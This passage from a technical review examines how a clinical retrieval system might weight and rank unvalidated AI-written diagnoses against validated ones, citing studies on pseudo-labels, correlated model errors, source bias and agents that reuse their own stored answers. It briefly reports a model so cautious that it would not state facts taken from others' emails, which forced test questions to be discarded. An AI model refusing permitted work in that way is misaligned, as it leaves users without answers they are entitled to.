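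Cai, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Language Models for Automated Label Generation*, got a similarly modest result with head CT reports, where labels really were scarce. An expert had annotated 444 of 4,038 reports, and a method modelled on *FixMatch* labelled the rest. The method did slightly better than plain supervised training, but the best models in the study did not use it. Cai and colleagues suspect that noisy pseudo-labels limited its performance, especially for rare findings.

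### Filtering generated answers

Recent work applies the same ideas to language models, where the pseudo-label is a chain of reasoning ending in an answer. In *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026) added a verifier, a second model that judges whether an answer is correct, and trained it on 200 mathematics problems with known answers. A small language model then attempted 100,000 further problems, and they kept the answers the verifier accepted with the highest confidence.

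| Training data | Accuracy on 500 test problems |
|---|---|
| None | 25.2% |
| 200 trusted answers | 26.6% |
| 200 trusted, plus all 100,000 generated | 25.6% |
| 200 trusted, plus 34,731 the verifier accepted | 27.4% |
| 200 trusted, plus the 2,911 it was surest of | 30.1% |
| 3,000 trusted answers | 30.6% |

The unfiltered answers barely helped, and the best result came from discarding 97% of them. The test is small enough that a difference of one or two points could be chance, but the gap between 25.6% and 30.1% is less likely to be. The method needed more than 200 labels, since Kato and colleagues used another 500 labelled problems to decide when to stop training. Even so, a modest number of trusted answers helped more when they were also used to train a verifier than when they served only as training examples.

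Kato and colleagues' results also depended on how they measured certainty. Answer quality barely improved when they selected answers by the verifier's raw probability, but it improved sharply when they used entropy, a measure of how widely the verifier spreads its probability over possible outputs, and kept only the top 10%.

Filtering generated questions can also reduce accuracy. *TriageRAG* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) studied a system that trains on questions it writes from medical texts, keeping a question only if its search step finds the source passage again. Average accuracy on six medical question sets was 63.96% before this training, 63.67% after one round and 63.01% after three. The filter had removed every example in which the search failed, so the model never trained on unhelpful passages and learned to rely on whatever it retrieved. Choosing questions at random gave 64.15%, and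 deliberately including failed searches gave 64.84%. These differences are small in medicine, but in computer science the same change raised accuracy from about 62% to 68%.

The closest link between this research and a case base is Semi-CoT, which He, Liu and Sanchez (2026), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision*, describe as a pilot. It doesn't retrain the model at all. A language model answers each unlabelled question $K$ times, and the program measures how much the answers disagree:

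$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of attempts that gave answer $c$. If all the attempts agree, $H = 0$. The program stores questions with low $H$ in a searchable bank, together with the majority answer, one line of reasoning and a reliability weight of $1 - H$. It later places some of them in the prompt for new questions.

Between 91% and 100% of the stored answers were correct, depending on the question set. Yet the bank added only two correct answers in 100 on one set and one in 100 on another, made no difference on a third, and led to one fewer correct answer out of 50 on the fourth. The program stored the reliability weights but didn't use them in the prompt. He, Liu and Sanchez explain the mixed results by separating reliability from relevance, since a correct worked example doesn't help if it concerns a different kind of problem. A retrieved patient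 case has the same two weaknesses, because its label may be wrong and the patient may not be similar enough.

### Deriving the weight of a retrieved record

Both weaknesses can go into one formula. Suppose there are only two possible diagnoses, infarction and no infarction, and the search returns one stored case for a new patient. Let $s$ be the probability that the stored patient truly had the same diagnosis as the new one, and $e$ the probability that the stored label is wrong. The label can match the new patient's true diagnosis in two ways:

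- The two patients share a diagnosis and the label is right, with probability $s(1-e)$.
- The two patients differ and the label is wrong, so that the errors cancel, with probability $(1-s)e$.

The total probability of a match is

$$q = s(1-e) + (1-s)e.$$

Equivalently, $q - \tfrac{1}{2} = 2\,(s - \tfrac{1}{2})(\tfrac{1}{2} - e)$, so the amounts by which similarity and label accuracy exceed $\tfrac{1}{2}$ are multiplied together. If either similarity or label accuracy equals $\tfrac{1}{2}$, then $q = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and the record carries no information.

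Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, turns $q$ into a weight. A label of "infarction" is $q/(1-q)$ times as likely for a patient who has an infarction as for one who doesn't. Taking natural logarithms lets the evidence from several records add up:

$$w = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The program starts with the log odds of infarction before the search, adds $w$ for every record labelled "infarction" and subtracts $w$ for every record labelled otherwise. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) note in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that a weighted vote of this kind is the best possible rule when the errors are independent.

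The following values are hypothetical. They assume that 2% of validated labels and 25% of unvalidated labels are wrong.

| Record | $s$ | $e$ | $q$ | Weight $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated, close match | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.884 | 2.03 |
| Unvalidated, close match | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.700 | 0.85 |
| Validated, loose match | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.596 | 0.39 |
| Unvalidated, loose match | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.550 | 0.20 |

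Among close matches, the validated record counts for more than twice as much as the unvalidated one. But an unvalidated close match counts for more than a validated loose one, so a search that always put validated records first would sometimes choose the less informative case. Similarity also limits how much weight validation can give a record. At $s = 0.9$, even a label that was certainly correct would weigh only $\ln 9$, or 2.20.

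The formula uses one error rate for both diagnoses, but the two rates usually differ. Zhaksylyk and colleagues' basic method missed 11% of tumour images and wrongly flagged 33% of the others. The share of stored labels that are wrong is also unsuitable as $e$, because it partly reflects how common the diagnosis is, which the starting odds already account for. In the Hamburg example, where the assistant stored "infarction" for every ruled-in patient, 200 of 497 entries (40%) were wrong, and using 40% as $e$ would give each "infarction" label a weight of 0.31. The formula should instead use the share of patients without an infarction who got the label (200 of 2,413, or 8%) and the share of patients with one who did not get it (69 of 366, or 19%). These two rates give the label a weight of 1.56.

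### Shared errors

Suppose the search for the woman with chest pressure returns four close matches: one validated record labelled "no infarction" and three unvalidated records labelled "infarction". If the errors in the three unvalidated labels are independent, their combined weight is $3 \times 0.85 \approx 2.54$ (0.85 is rounded), which is more than the validated record's 2.03.

Independence is a strong assumption when one assistant wrote all three labels. Perhaps it misreads the same ECG pattern every time. In the extreme case, a single systematic error, with probability 0.25, flips all three labels together. Three labels of "infarction" can then arise either because the assistant was right and all three patients match the new one, or because it was wrong and all three differ from her. The ratio of the probabilities becomes

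$$\frac{(1-e)s^3 + e(1-s)^3}{(1-e)(1-s)^3 + e s^3} = \frac{0.547}{0.183} \approx 2.99$$

and its logarithm is 1.09. The first record contributes 0.85, the second adds 0.22 and the third only 0.03. However many more such records the search returns, the ratio cannot exceed $(1-e)/e = 3$, so their combined weight can never exceed $\ln 3$, about 1.10. The validated record now wins, and would still win against a hundred of them.

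The difference could affect a patient's care. In Hamburg, 13% of patients had an infarction. Starting from that rate and using only the three unvalidated records, a program that treated the records as independent would estimate a 66% chance of infarction, while one that allowed for their shared error would estimate 31%.

Balasubramanian and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. They describe a situation in which every judge is right more often than not, but there is a fixed chance that nearly all of them lean towards the wrong answer together. A method that assumes the judges err independently treats this agreement as decisive evidence and keeps making mistakes however many judges there are. Accounting for how the errors are linked can make a method almost perfectly accurate in the same situation.

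Real language models do share errors, even when different companies build them:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of them.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from three models on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At that level, averaging the three reduces random error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts would.
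- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models tend to share more of their errors than weaker ones, so better models may not make agreement more informative.

In these studies, several models answered the same question, whereas a case base holds one model's answers about several similar patients. The two kinds of dependence are not identical, but a misconception built into the model would produce both. Errors in an assistant's records are therefore probably closer to shared than to independent, and simply counting the records would overstate the evidence.

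Validated records can share errors too. If the search matches patients on chest pressure but overlooks the feature that separates them, all the retrieved cases may be misleading in the same way. With $s = 0.9$, a fully shared mismatch of this kind limits the combined weight of any number of validated records to $\ln 9$, or 2.20, which is still twice the limit for the unvalidated records.

### How far the comparison with training holds

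Training combines thousands of examples, so independent errors partly cancel out, but an answer based on retrieved cases may depend on only one to five. If a quarter of the labels are wrong and the errors are independent, a prompt with five unvalidated cases has a 76% chance of containing at least one wrong label and a 10% chance that most of its labels are wrong. With one case, the chance that the only label is wrong is 25%. The argument for caution is therefore stronger in retrieval than in training, at least for random errors.

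A wrong label is much easier to correct in a case base than in a trained model. Once the hospital marks the man's diagnosis as refuted, the next search will return the corrected version. If a model had already trained on his label, editing one entry would not remove its effect, and the hospital would have to retrain the model or accept the mistake. Storing an unvalidated label is therefore less risky than training on one, provided that somebody does go back and correct it. Even then, the correction can't change the answer already given to the woman who arrived twenty minutes after him.

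The weight also works differently in a prompt than in training. In training, doubling $\lambda$ doubles the contribution of the pseudo-labels. A language model given five cases in a prompt does not compute the sum described above, and it is not guaranteed to treat a record marked "0.85" as less than half as informative as one marked "2.03". The weights are easier to apply in the search step, before the cases are added to the prompt.

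### Evidence that unchecked labels can be good enough

Some studies have found that unchecked labels do nearly as well as checked ones. The most direct comparison comes from accounting. In *IFRS Compliance Verification*, Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked three language models from different companies whether passages in financial statements met particular reporting rules. They then trained a search program to match rules with passages, once on 4,930 pairs to which all three models gave the same label and once on 1,616 pairs labelled by human analysts.

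The two versions performed about equally well, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. Results were slightly better with human labels on rules that had appeared in training, and better with model labels on new rules. The test included only 25 new rules. The stronger program found a relevant passage among its top 15 results for 12 of them (48%) with model labels and 8 (32%) with human labels.

The comparison used three times as many model labels as human ones, so each model label may have been worth considerably less than a human one. The two sets also covered different pairs. The analysts labelled only the pairs on which the models had disagreed, which were presumably the hardest, and on a sample that several analysts labelled, they agreed with one another only 66% of the time. No human checked the models' unanimous labels, so their error rate is unknown. For a hospital, the comparison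 shows that plentiful labels of uncertain quality can sometimes make up for a shortage of expert ones, at least for training a search program.

The same study shows why it is worth measuring each source's errors. On the disputed pairs, one of the three models answered "not complied" 95.5% of the time, regardless of what the passage said. A simple majority vote, which weighted all three models equally, had an F1 score of 0.671, below the best single model's 0.713. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.) A program that learned from human labels when to trust each model scored 0.817.

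Lovitt and colleagues offer clearer evidence that unchecked labels can help, and that checking some of them helps more. They had 500 posts with trusted labels and used five versions of their model to label another 1,500. The five versions disagreed on 444 of these posts, where the labels were most likely to be wrong. Two people checked the majority label on each of the 444 and found it correct 64.6% of the time. For posts describing a past suicide attempt, the rarest category, the F1 score was 0.47 with trusted labels alone, 0.59 with the unchecked labels added and 0.72 after the corrections.

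These gains may be somewhat inflated, because the five versions had between them trained on every labelled post, including those that Lovitt and colleagues later used to score the final model. But that model also came fourth of 21 teams in a competition, where it was tested on 100 posts held by the organisers, so the improvement is probably real.

Even the breast-pathology study doesn't support a fixed discount. Zhaksylyk and colleagues tried 0.5, 1 and 2 for the weight $\lambda$, and 1 worked best in both versions of their method. Because there were slightly fewer pseudo-labels than expert labels, a weight of 1 gave each pseudo-label a little more influence than each expert label. The differences in results were small compared with the uncertainty, so the study shows that a lower weight isn't automatically better, but not that the two kinds of label were equally good.

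### Weighting by measured error

The weight $w$ depends on how often labels of a given kind are wrong and whether they tend to be wrong together, not on whether a person or a program wrote them. Suppose a check of past cases found that an assistant's labels were wrong 5% of the time, and that doctors' first impressions, recorded before any test result, were wrong 15% of the time. For close matches with $s = 0.9$, the assistant's label would weigh 1.82 and the doctor's 1.27. A rule that always ranked model output below human entries would favor the less accurate labels here, and so would a search that used HL7's label for AI involvement as a measure of quality.

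An unvalidated record should usually get less weight than a validated one because its error rate is usually higher and because one model's errors are likely to recur across its records. How much less has to be determined empirically, and the answer may differ between common and rare diagnoses and may change whenever the hospital updates the model. The breast-pathology results suggest that the model's own confidence is not a safe substitute for $e$, so the hospital has to estimate $e$ by auditing stored cases against later evidence. Any figure it uses before then, including the 25% in this example, is a guess.

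## Ranking validated records above unvalidated ones

A prompt has room for only a few stored cases, so the search step can limit the influence of unvalidated records by returning fewer of them. The ranking rule determines which records replace them.

### Five ranking rules

Suppose the assistant can retrieve two stored cases when the woman with chest pressure arrives, and the store holds four candidates.

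| Case | Patient | Stored outcome | Status | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The man who arrived 20 minutes earlier | Infarction | Unvalidated | 0.93 |
| D | Another patient from the same morning | Infarction | Unvalidated | 0.90 |
| B | A woman with chest pressure, seen last month | No infarction | Validated | 0.88 |
| C | A man with chest pain after a fall | No infarction | Validated | 0.61 |

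Similarity alone returns A and D, which are two guesses by the same assistant. There are at least five alternatives:

1. **Exclusion.** Remove every unvalidated record and rank the rest by similarity. This returns B and C.
2. **Strict priority.** Fill the places with validated records first, in order of similarity, and use unvalidated ones only if places remain. This also returns B and C. With three places it would add A, whereas exclusion would leave the third place empty.
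3. **Priority with a floor.** Discard every record below a minimum similarity, then apply strict priority. A floor of 0.75 removes C, so the search returns B and A.
4. **Status weight.** Multiply the similarity of each unvalidated record by a number below 1. With 0.42, the ratio of the two close-match weights (0.85 and 2.03), A scores 0.39 and D scores 0.38. The search returns B and C again.
5. **Separate lists.** Retrieve the best validated record and the best unvalidated one, and label each in the prompt. This returns B and A.

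Case C is reliable, but it concerns a different problem. A model that receives B and C gets "no infarction" twice, although only B resembles the woman. If it receives A and B instead, it gets one case with an infarction and one without, and the labels can show which one somebody has confirmed.

### Relevance and reliability are separate quantities

The multiplier of 0.42 compares two records that are equally close to the new patient. Multiplying cosine similarity by it also assumes that a case with a similarity of 0.61 is about two-thirds as useful as one at 0.93. However, in the formula for a record's weight, usefulness reaches zero when the chance of a shared diagnosis is one half.

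If the four similarities were probabilities of a shared diagnosis, and the error rates were still 2% and 25%, the weights would be 1.86 for B, 0.92 for A, 0.85 for D and 0.43 for C. Cosine similarity is not a probability, so these values are only illustrative, but they put A well above C, which multiplication did not. Subtracting a baseline before multiplying has much the same effect. With a baseline of 0.5, B scores 0.38, A 0.18, D 0.17 and C 0.11.

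A milder multiplier would also work here, since any value from about 0.66 to 0.97 returns B and A. That range depends on these four similarities, so it would be different for another patient's search.

The exact floor matters less, since any value above 0.61 and up to 0.88 gives the same result. The drawback is that a small difference in score near the floor can determine whether a validated case is included. With a floor of 0.75, a validated case scoring 0.76 outranks an unvalidated one scoring 0.93, but a validated case scoring 0.74 is dropped.

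A hospital can set the similarity floor from its own data by pairing validated cases and counting how often the pairs at each level of similarity had the same confirmed diagnosis. The floor should be where agreement is clearly higher than chance. In the Hamburg study, where 13% of patients had an infarction, two patients picked at random would have the same diagnosis ("infarction" or "no infarction") 77% of the time. The hospital has to set the floor again whenever it changes the encoder.

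Whichever rule the system uses, it makes sense to cap the number of unvalidated records from one assistant. Its records probably share errors, so a second close match adds little to the first and takes a place that a different kind of case could have filled.

### Tests of source weighting

No published test appears to directly compare the answers from the same clinical case base when records are ranked by similarity and when validated records are ranked first. Experiments with EHRAgent, an agent that queries hospital records, concern which results to store rather than how to rank them.

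The closest test of this kind of ranking used documents instead of patients. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) gave each type of source a fixed weight, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers to 0.30 for AI-generated text. For each of ten health questions, the program fetched the 15 most similar documents from a collection of 120. It then multiplied each document's similarity by its source weight and kept the five with the highest scores.

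Ranking by similarity alone filled 24 of the 50 places (five for each of ten questions) with on-topic documents, and adding the source weights raised that to 36. This improvement is slightly odd because Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon judged relevance by topic alone, and a source weight contains no information about topic. Perhaps the on-topic documents in this small collection tended to come from highly rated sources.

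The weights were much less effective against misleading documents. Ten of the 120 documents contained false medical claims, and all ten had low-rated source labels. They filled 16 of the 50 places before weighting and 14 after, and on two questions their number rose from one to two. Reranking is limited to the documents already fetched, and it penalises harmless blog posts along with dangerous ones. In a further test, misleading documents with falsely high labels were even harder to suppress.

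The size of the penalty mattered. On four of the questions, a narrow range of weights raised the number of on-topic documents from 10 to only 11 out of 20, while the original weights raised it to 16. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon chose the weights by judgement and ran no significance tests, so these numbers can't be assumed to transfer to a hospital.

Their label for AI-generated text also shows who wrote a document, not whether it has been checked, so the assistant's diagnosis would keep its weight of 0.30 even after angiography had confirmed it. *ClinicBot* (2026), a chatbot that prioritizes stronger guideline evidence, has a related limit. Its developers reasonably object that medical RAG systems typically treat all retrieved evidence equally, but a guideline's evidence grade describes the research behind a recommendation, not the accuracy of one patient's diagnosis.

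### Evidence that is relevant and wrong

Much of the work on filtering retrieved text aims to remove irrelevant passages, but an unvalidated diagnosis may come from a very similar patient and still be false.

Zhang, Catalano and colleagues studied this problem with the output of medical tools in *Not All Evidence Is Admissible* (2026). In one test, three programs outlined the optic disc (the spot where the nerve leaves the eye) and the cup at its centre in 400 photographs of the retina. A cup that is large relative to the disc suggests glaucoma, so a badly drawn outline produces a wrong number that is highly relevant to the diagnosis and looks as precise as any other.

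When the language model received all three measurements for every patient, 178 of its 400 answers changed from right to wrong. Accuracy was 0.83 when all three measurements were good, 0.61 when one was bad, and below 0.5 when two or three were.

Their remedy is a checker, a second copy of the same model that compares each measurement with the photograph and passes on only the ones it accepts. The checker never sees the first model's answer, so it can't favour measurements that agree with it. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on chest X-rays and on written medical questions:

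| What the model received | Glaucoma | Chest X-ray | Written questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool output | 0.636 | 0.676 | 65.0% |
| All tool output | 0.627 | 0.821 | 72.3% |
| A random selection of the same size as the checker's | 0.637 | 0.803 | 71.8% |
| The checker's selection | 0.730 | 0.837 | 72.9% |

The two image columns show balanced accuracy, which counts healthy and diseased patients equally. The checker helped most on glaucoma, where the tools made the most mistakes. On the other two tasks, passing everything on worked almost as well as using the checker.

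The random selection is a valuable control because a filter can improve answers just by shortening the prompt. A trial of validated-first ranking would need a similar control run that drops as many records as the status rule does, but picks them at random.

Separating the checker from the model also seems to matter. When one model called the tools, judged their output and answered within a single prompt, it scored 0.544 on glaucoma, lower than with no measurements. The separate checker still let through about one in five of the bad measurements.

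Such a checker has less evidence to use in a case base. It can compare an outline with the photograph, but it can't determine whether the man had a myocardial infarction by comparing his stored diagnosis with the woman's symptoms. It would need his own ECG and troponin results. It could then reject a stored diagnosis of infarction if a series of troponin values was flat, but that series doesn't exist twenty minutes after his arrival.

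### Links to the underlying evidence

A stored case is more useful to a checker or a doctor if it links to the evidence behind it. *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TierMem, a system for conversational assistants that uses such links. It keeps short summaries in one tier and the full conversation in another, as pages that nobody can change. Each summary links to the pages it came from. A small model called the router decides whether the summaries are enough to answer a question, and if they aren't, the system opens the linked pages.

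The full pages are necessary because the program writes its summaries before anyone knows what the questions will be. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a summary reduces "severe peanut allergy" to "dietary preferences", so an assistant that reads only the summary can't tell whether a snack is safe.

On 1,540 questions about long conversations, the system answered 75.5% correctly from summaries alone and 87.3% from the full pages. With the router, it answered 85.1% correctly while reading about half as much text as the full-page version. The router missed 28% of the questions that needed the full pages, so a clinical version would sometimes answer from a summary when it should have opened the results. When the system opened the pages, it answered 81.7% correctly with links to guide it and 77.5% without.

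After opening the pages, TierMem can also store the new detail it finds as a summary linked to its source. Over three rounds of the same questions, the number it answered from summaries alone rose from 932 to 1,245, while overall accuracy fell slightly, from 85.1% to 84.5%. This is an easy test because the questions repeat, so the system stores exactly the details it will need again.

In what Zhu and colleagues call "verified write-back", the check establishes only that a detail appears in the source pages. That is enough for a question about what somebody said, but if the page is an unchecked note by the assistant, write-back would mark the note's mistakes as verified. In a case base, a record would have to link to clinical evidence such as the troponin series or the angiogram.

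A summary can also omit who made a claim. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) describes Veracium, a software library that stores third-party statements as claims attached to the person who made them. If a claim has no other support, the assistant may show it in a section marked as unverified but must never assert it. A stored item that draws on several sources gets the trust level of the least trusted one.

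Spencer tested the underlying design by planting false claims in emails to fictional users, then asking 14 questions that each invited the assistant to repeat one. When the assistant used a store that kept each claim attached to its author, it made no false assertions in 42 attempts. With each of two stores that merged everything into plain text, it failed on two of the 14 questions. It did as well with the complete transcript, which still showed who had written what, as with the store that kept authors attached. Spencer estimates that, with only 14 distinct questions, the true failure rate of the successful designs could still be as high as 19%.

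The weakest-source rule would suit a case base. If the assistant diagnosed the woman partly from the man's unvalidated entry, her record could not rank above his until somebody checked her own outcome. But this kind of caution can also keep a model from answering. While preparing the test, Spencer had to discard five of 220 questions because a careful model would not state facts that it had only from someone else's email, such as a message from a relative.

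### Machine-written text may rank higher

All these ranking rules start from similarity scores, which may be higher for records written by a language model. Researchers call this source bias.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 search models on 14 collections. Each collection held human-written passages and machine-written versions designed to have the same meaning, so an unbiased search would rank the two about equally. The researchers measured each kind's share of the top five results, giving more weight to higher ranks.

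Five of the search models were trained on questions paired with passages that people had marked as relevant, and these models ranked machine-written text higher in nearly every test. On a collection of coronavirus research, machine-written text made up 57% to 67% of the weighted top five, depending on the model. On a collection of medical and nutrition articles, its share was only 53% to 54%. General-purpose encoders gave mixed results, with machine-written shares ranging from 49% to 62% on the coronavirus collection.

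In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) followed individual search models through training and reached a similar conclusion. Before training on labelled web searches, one model, Contriever, ranked the correct human-written passage first for 27.7% of a set of scientific claims and the machine-written version first for 22.7%. After this training, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%.

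The two groups disagree about the cause of the bias. Huang and colleagues found that passages marked as relevant tend to use more predictable wording and more specific terms, as machine-written text does, so a search model can learn to score that style higher. Xion and Nejdl tested predictability as an explanation and found that it matched relevance about as often as chance. The results are closer than they seem, because the correlation between predictability and search score in Huang and colleagues' data was only about −0.02 to −0.03, so predictability can explain very little by itself. Both groups attribute the bias to training rather than to this type of search in general. Keyword search does not consistently favor human-written or machine-written text, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

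In the chest-pain example, D leads B by only 0.02, so a small bonus for style could explain the order. The bonus would matter most in a store where doctors wrote the validated cases and the assistant wrote the others. If the assistant writes every case description and the hospital adds a confirmed outcome later, all the records have the same style and the effect should largely cancel out.

Xion and Nejdl also found that search models trained on machine-written collections became strongly biased toward machine-written text. A hospital that tuned its search program on case descriptions written by its assistant might therefore introduce a bias the original program didn't have.

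Huang and colleagues offer a correction that needs no retraining. They take the vectors of paired passages, average the difference between the machine-written and human-written versions, and scale the result to length 1 to get a direction $n$. They then remove that direction from each stored vector $v$:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot n)\,n$$

Across five collections, this left 10% to 67% of the original preference, depending on the search model. Changing the training examples also reduced the bias but made the search results less accurate. A hospital could first check for the problem by having its assistant rewrite a sample of doctors' case descriptions and seeing which version ranks higher.

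### What the model does with retrieved cases

Ranking determines what enters the prompt, but the language model may still give a retrieved case too much weight. In *Enhancing Clinical Decision Support and Differential Diagnosis with Knowledge Graphs*, retrieved text sometimes displaced a classifier's correct diagnosis, even though the text came from respected clinical guidance. The cause was more likely poor coverage than poor sources. The store held 19 typical patterns of blood results, the simulated patients had 103 different diseases, and the program always returned the three closest patterns, however distant they were. A minimum similarity threshold might have prevented some of these failures, but the study did not test one.

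Citations did not reveal the problem. Of the 96 usable answers, 94 cited retrieved evidence. A second language model scored how well each answer was grounded in that evidence, and the average was 3.60 out of 5 when the classifier was right and 3.63 when it was wrong. The comparison is rough because the classifier was wrong in only eight cases, but an answer can evidently follow its sources and still name the wrong disease.

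Evidence is mixed on whether labels in the prompt can tell a model which cases to trust. In another of Spencer's tests, which used six emails, a plain-text store led the assistant to assert three of the false claims. Marking a claim "unconfirmed" did not stop the assistant from asserting it.

Vinayaka (2026), in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, found that labeling remembered facts as current or outdated can have a large effect on accuracy. Each question came with about ten remembered facts, some of them out of date ("I live in Boston", followed a month later by "I moved to Austin"). Without labels, GPT-4o-mini answered 62.3% of the questions correctly. Accuracy rose by 15.7 percentage points when every label was right, but fell by 11.8 points compared with no labels when only 61% were right.

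The two results may be compatible. Vinayaka's model could often choose a current fact over an outdated one, whereas an email claim may have been the only information on its subject. If so, a model would discount an unvalidated record more readily when the prompt also contains a validated record on the same subject. That is a reason to list validated and unvalidated records separately, although neither study tested the idea. Benchmarks such as *The SMeL Test* (2025) measure whether a model discounts dubious sources in its prompt, and a hospital could run a similar test with its own status labels before relying on those labels.

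*Medi-Gemma* (Quadri, Xue and colleagues, 2026) prioritizes the patient record with an instruction instead of a label. Its wound-care assistant looks up the patient's most recent visit in a table and adds it to the prompt, with an instruction to prioritize it over anything the search returns, so that an old note doesn't override newer information about the wound. Imperial College London's *Relevance Over Recall* supports such designs more generally, arguing that clinical AI should give less weight to old, inaccurate or superseded information.

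Quadri and colleagues call the inserted block validated, but the program only confirms that the patient exists and finds the latest entry. It also replaces missing measurements with zero. If the same table supplies the prompt, as their description suggests, a wound that nobody measured could appear with an area of zero, along with an instruction to trust that value. They report that each component worked on representative queries but do not compare answers with and without the inserted block.

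### The cost of strict rules

A store restricted to validated cases will have gaps, especially for rare conditions. Suppose a hospital's case base holds 20,000 patients and one in ten has a validated outcome. A condition that affects one patient in 1,000 will have about 20 stored cases, with a 12% chance that none is validated. A condition that affects one in 5,000 will have about four, with a 66% chance that none is validated. If none is, a system that excludes unvalidated cases will return either nothing or validated patients with other diseases, which may be worse.

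*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes the same trade-off for public information, where a curated collection lets a service trust its sources but can't cover every question. In medicine, published case reports could fill some of the gaps. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) retrieves such reports for models and tests them on questions outside the guidelines. A report of one patient is limited evidence, but it at least has an identifiable author and a described outcome.

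Strict rules also depend on accurate status labels. Vinayaka measured this by deleting every fact labelled as outdated, unless the question was about the past. With perfect labels, deletion raised accuracy by about 19 to 23 percentage points across three models. The gain shrank as Vinayaka corrupted more of the labels, and with the least reliable labels tested, deletion lowered accuracy by about 18 points. Deletion stopped helping when the share of correct labels fell to between 67% and 76%, depending on the model. Vinayaka warns against using these figures as thresholds elsewhere, because the type of error matters as well as the number of errors.

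Deleting a needed fact did more damage than keeping an outdated one. A separate test corrupted labels in one direction at a time, at a 40% rate. Filtering still gained 10.7 points when the errors kept outdated facts, but lost 3.3 points when they removed current ones.

In a case base, a confirmed case still marked "provisional" because nobody updated it is equivalent to a wrongly deleted fact, and a guess marked as confirmed is equivalent to a wrongly kept one. The relative harm of the two errors may be different here. Vinayaka's questions often depended on a single fact, whereas a hospital with hundreds of infarctions on file can lose one and retrieve another, and a false confirmation might mislead doctors more than a missing case would. Losing a case matters much more when a disease has only four on file.

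Vinayaka's solution was to test the policy before using it. At each level of label quality, Vinayaka used half of the questions to choose between deleting facts and keeping them all without labels, and the other half to measure the result. Accuracy was 65.5%, compared with 64.1% for always deleting and 56.9% for always keeping all facts unlabelled. The advantage over always deleting is small and comes from one model on artificial data.

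A hospital could do the same with past patients whose diagnoses it has since confirmed. It would restore the case base to its state on the day each patient arrived, run the competing ranking rules, and compare the answers with the confirmed diagnoses, separately for common and rare conditions. The case base would need to keep the date of every status change, because a record that was unconfirmed when the patient arrived may be marked as confirmed now.

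## What happens when a system reuses its own unvalidated decisions

The ranking rules compared so far assume a fixed store, but an assistant that saves its answers adds to the store with every patient. In the chest-pain example, the assistant retrieves the man's unvalidated entry for the woman, suggests infarction for her too, and saves that answer as a new case. The next patient with chest pressure may then match two entries labelled "infarction", although the woman's entry was based partly on the man's. In this feedback loop, the system makes a decision, stores it, retrieves it for a similar patient, and makes a similar decision. Such loops can also run through a patient's notes or model training, but the experiments below use a searchable store and an unchanging model.

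### The EHRAgent experiment

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2026; first appeared May 2025) is the closest test of this loop on hospital data. The study used EHRAgent, which answers questions about hospital records by writing code to query the database, and does not make diagnoses. For each question, EHRAgent retrieves the four most similar past questions and the code it wrote for them, and uses these as examples.

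Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for what an agent could store as it worked through 2,392 questions about MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. The agent started with 100 stored examples.

| What the agent stored | Accuracy | Records at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 100 |
| Every answer | 13.0% | About 2,500 |
| Answers a model judge approved | 31.4% | 1,881 |
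| Only answers that matched the answer key | 38.9% | 1,012 |

The agent performed worse when it stored every new record than when it stored none. With every record stored, its accuracy was 13%, so about 87% of the new records were wrong, and the agent used them as examples for later questions.

The result for the model judge is more surprising. For EHRAgent, the "judge" was only the agent's own signal that it had finished the task. About 1,780 answers passed this check, but the agent got only about 750 questions right in that run, so more than half of the answers that passed must have been wrong. This crude filter still helped a great deal, and accuracy with the large store of unvalidated records was almost twice as high as with the very small set of fixed examples. Perhaps unfinished code made an especially bad example, or partly wrong code still showed the agent how the database was organised.

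The study is limited as evidence about clinical case bases. The main model was GPT-4o-mini, which is small and now dated, although GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 showed similar trends on a self-driving task. The strictest rule stands in for human review, but it works by comparison with an answer key. A clinician would take longer and miss some errors, and there is no answer key for a new patient. The experiment supports filtering, but it doesn't show how far down the ranking a hospital should place an unvalidated record.

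### Experience following

Xiong and colleagues found that when a new question closely resembles a retrieved one, the agent's output tends to resemble the retrieved output, which they call experience following. For EHRAgent, they used vectors to compare the questions and a program that detects plagiarised code to compare the answers. Similar questions need similar code anyway, so this correlation doesn't prove that the agent was copying.

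Their error-free comparison runs are better evidence. The researchers tested a self-driving agent that plans a car's path using the most similar stored situation. For each storage rule, they also ran a version that retrieved the same situations but replaced the agent's stored paths with the correct ones, so any difference between the two versions came from errors in the stored paths.

The error-free version did better from the start. When the agent stored every path, or every path a model judge approved, that lead kept growing, as one would expect if errors were causing further errors. When the agent stored only paths close to the correct one, it gradually caught up and, after about 2,000 tasks, overtook the error-free version. Xiong and colleagues found this surprising and did not establish the cause.

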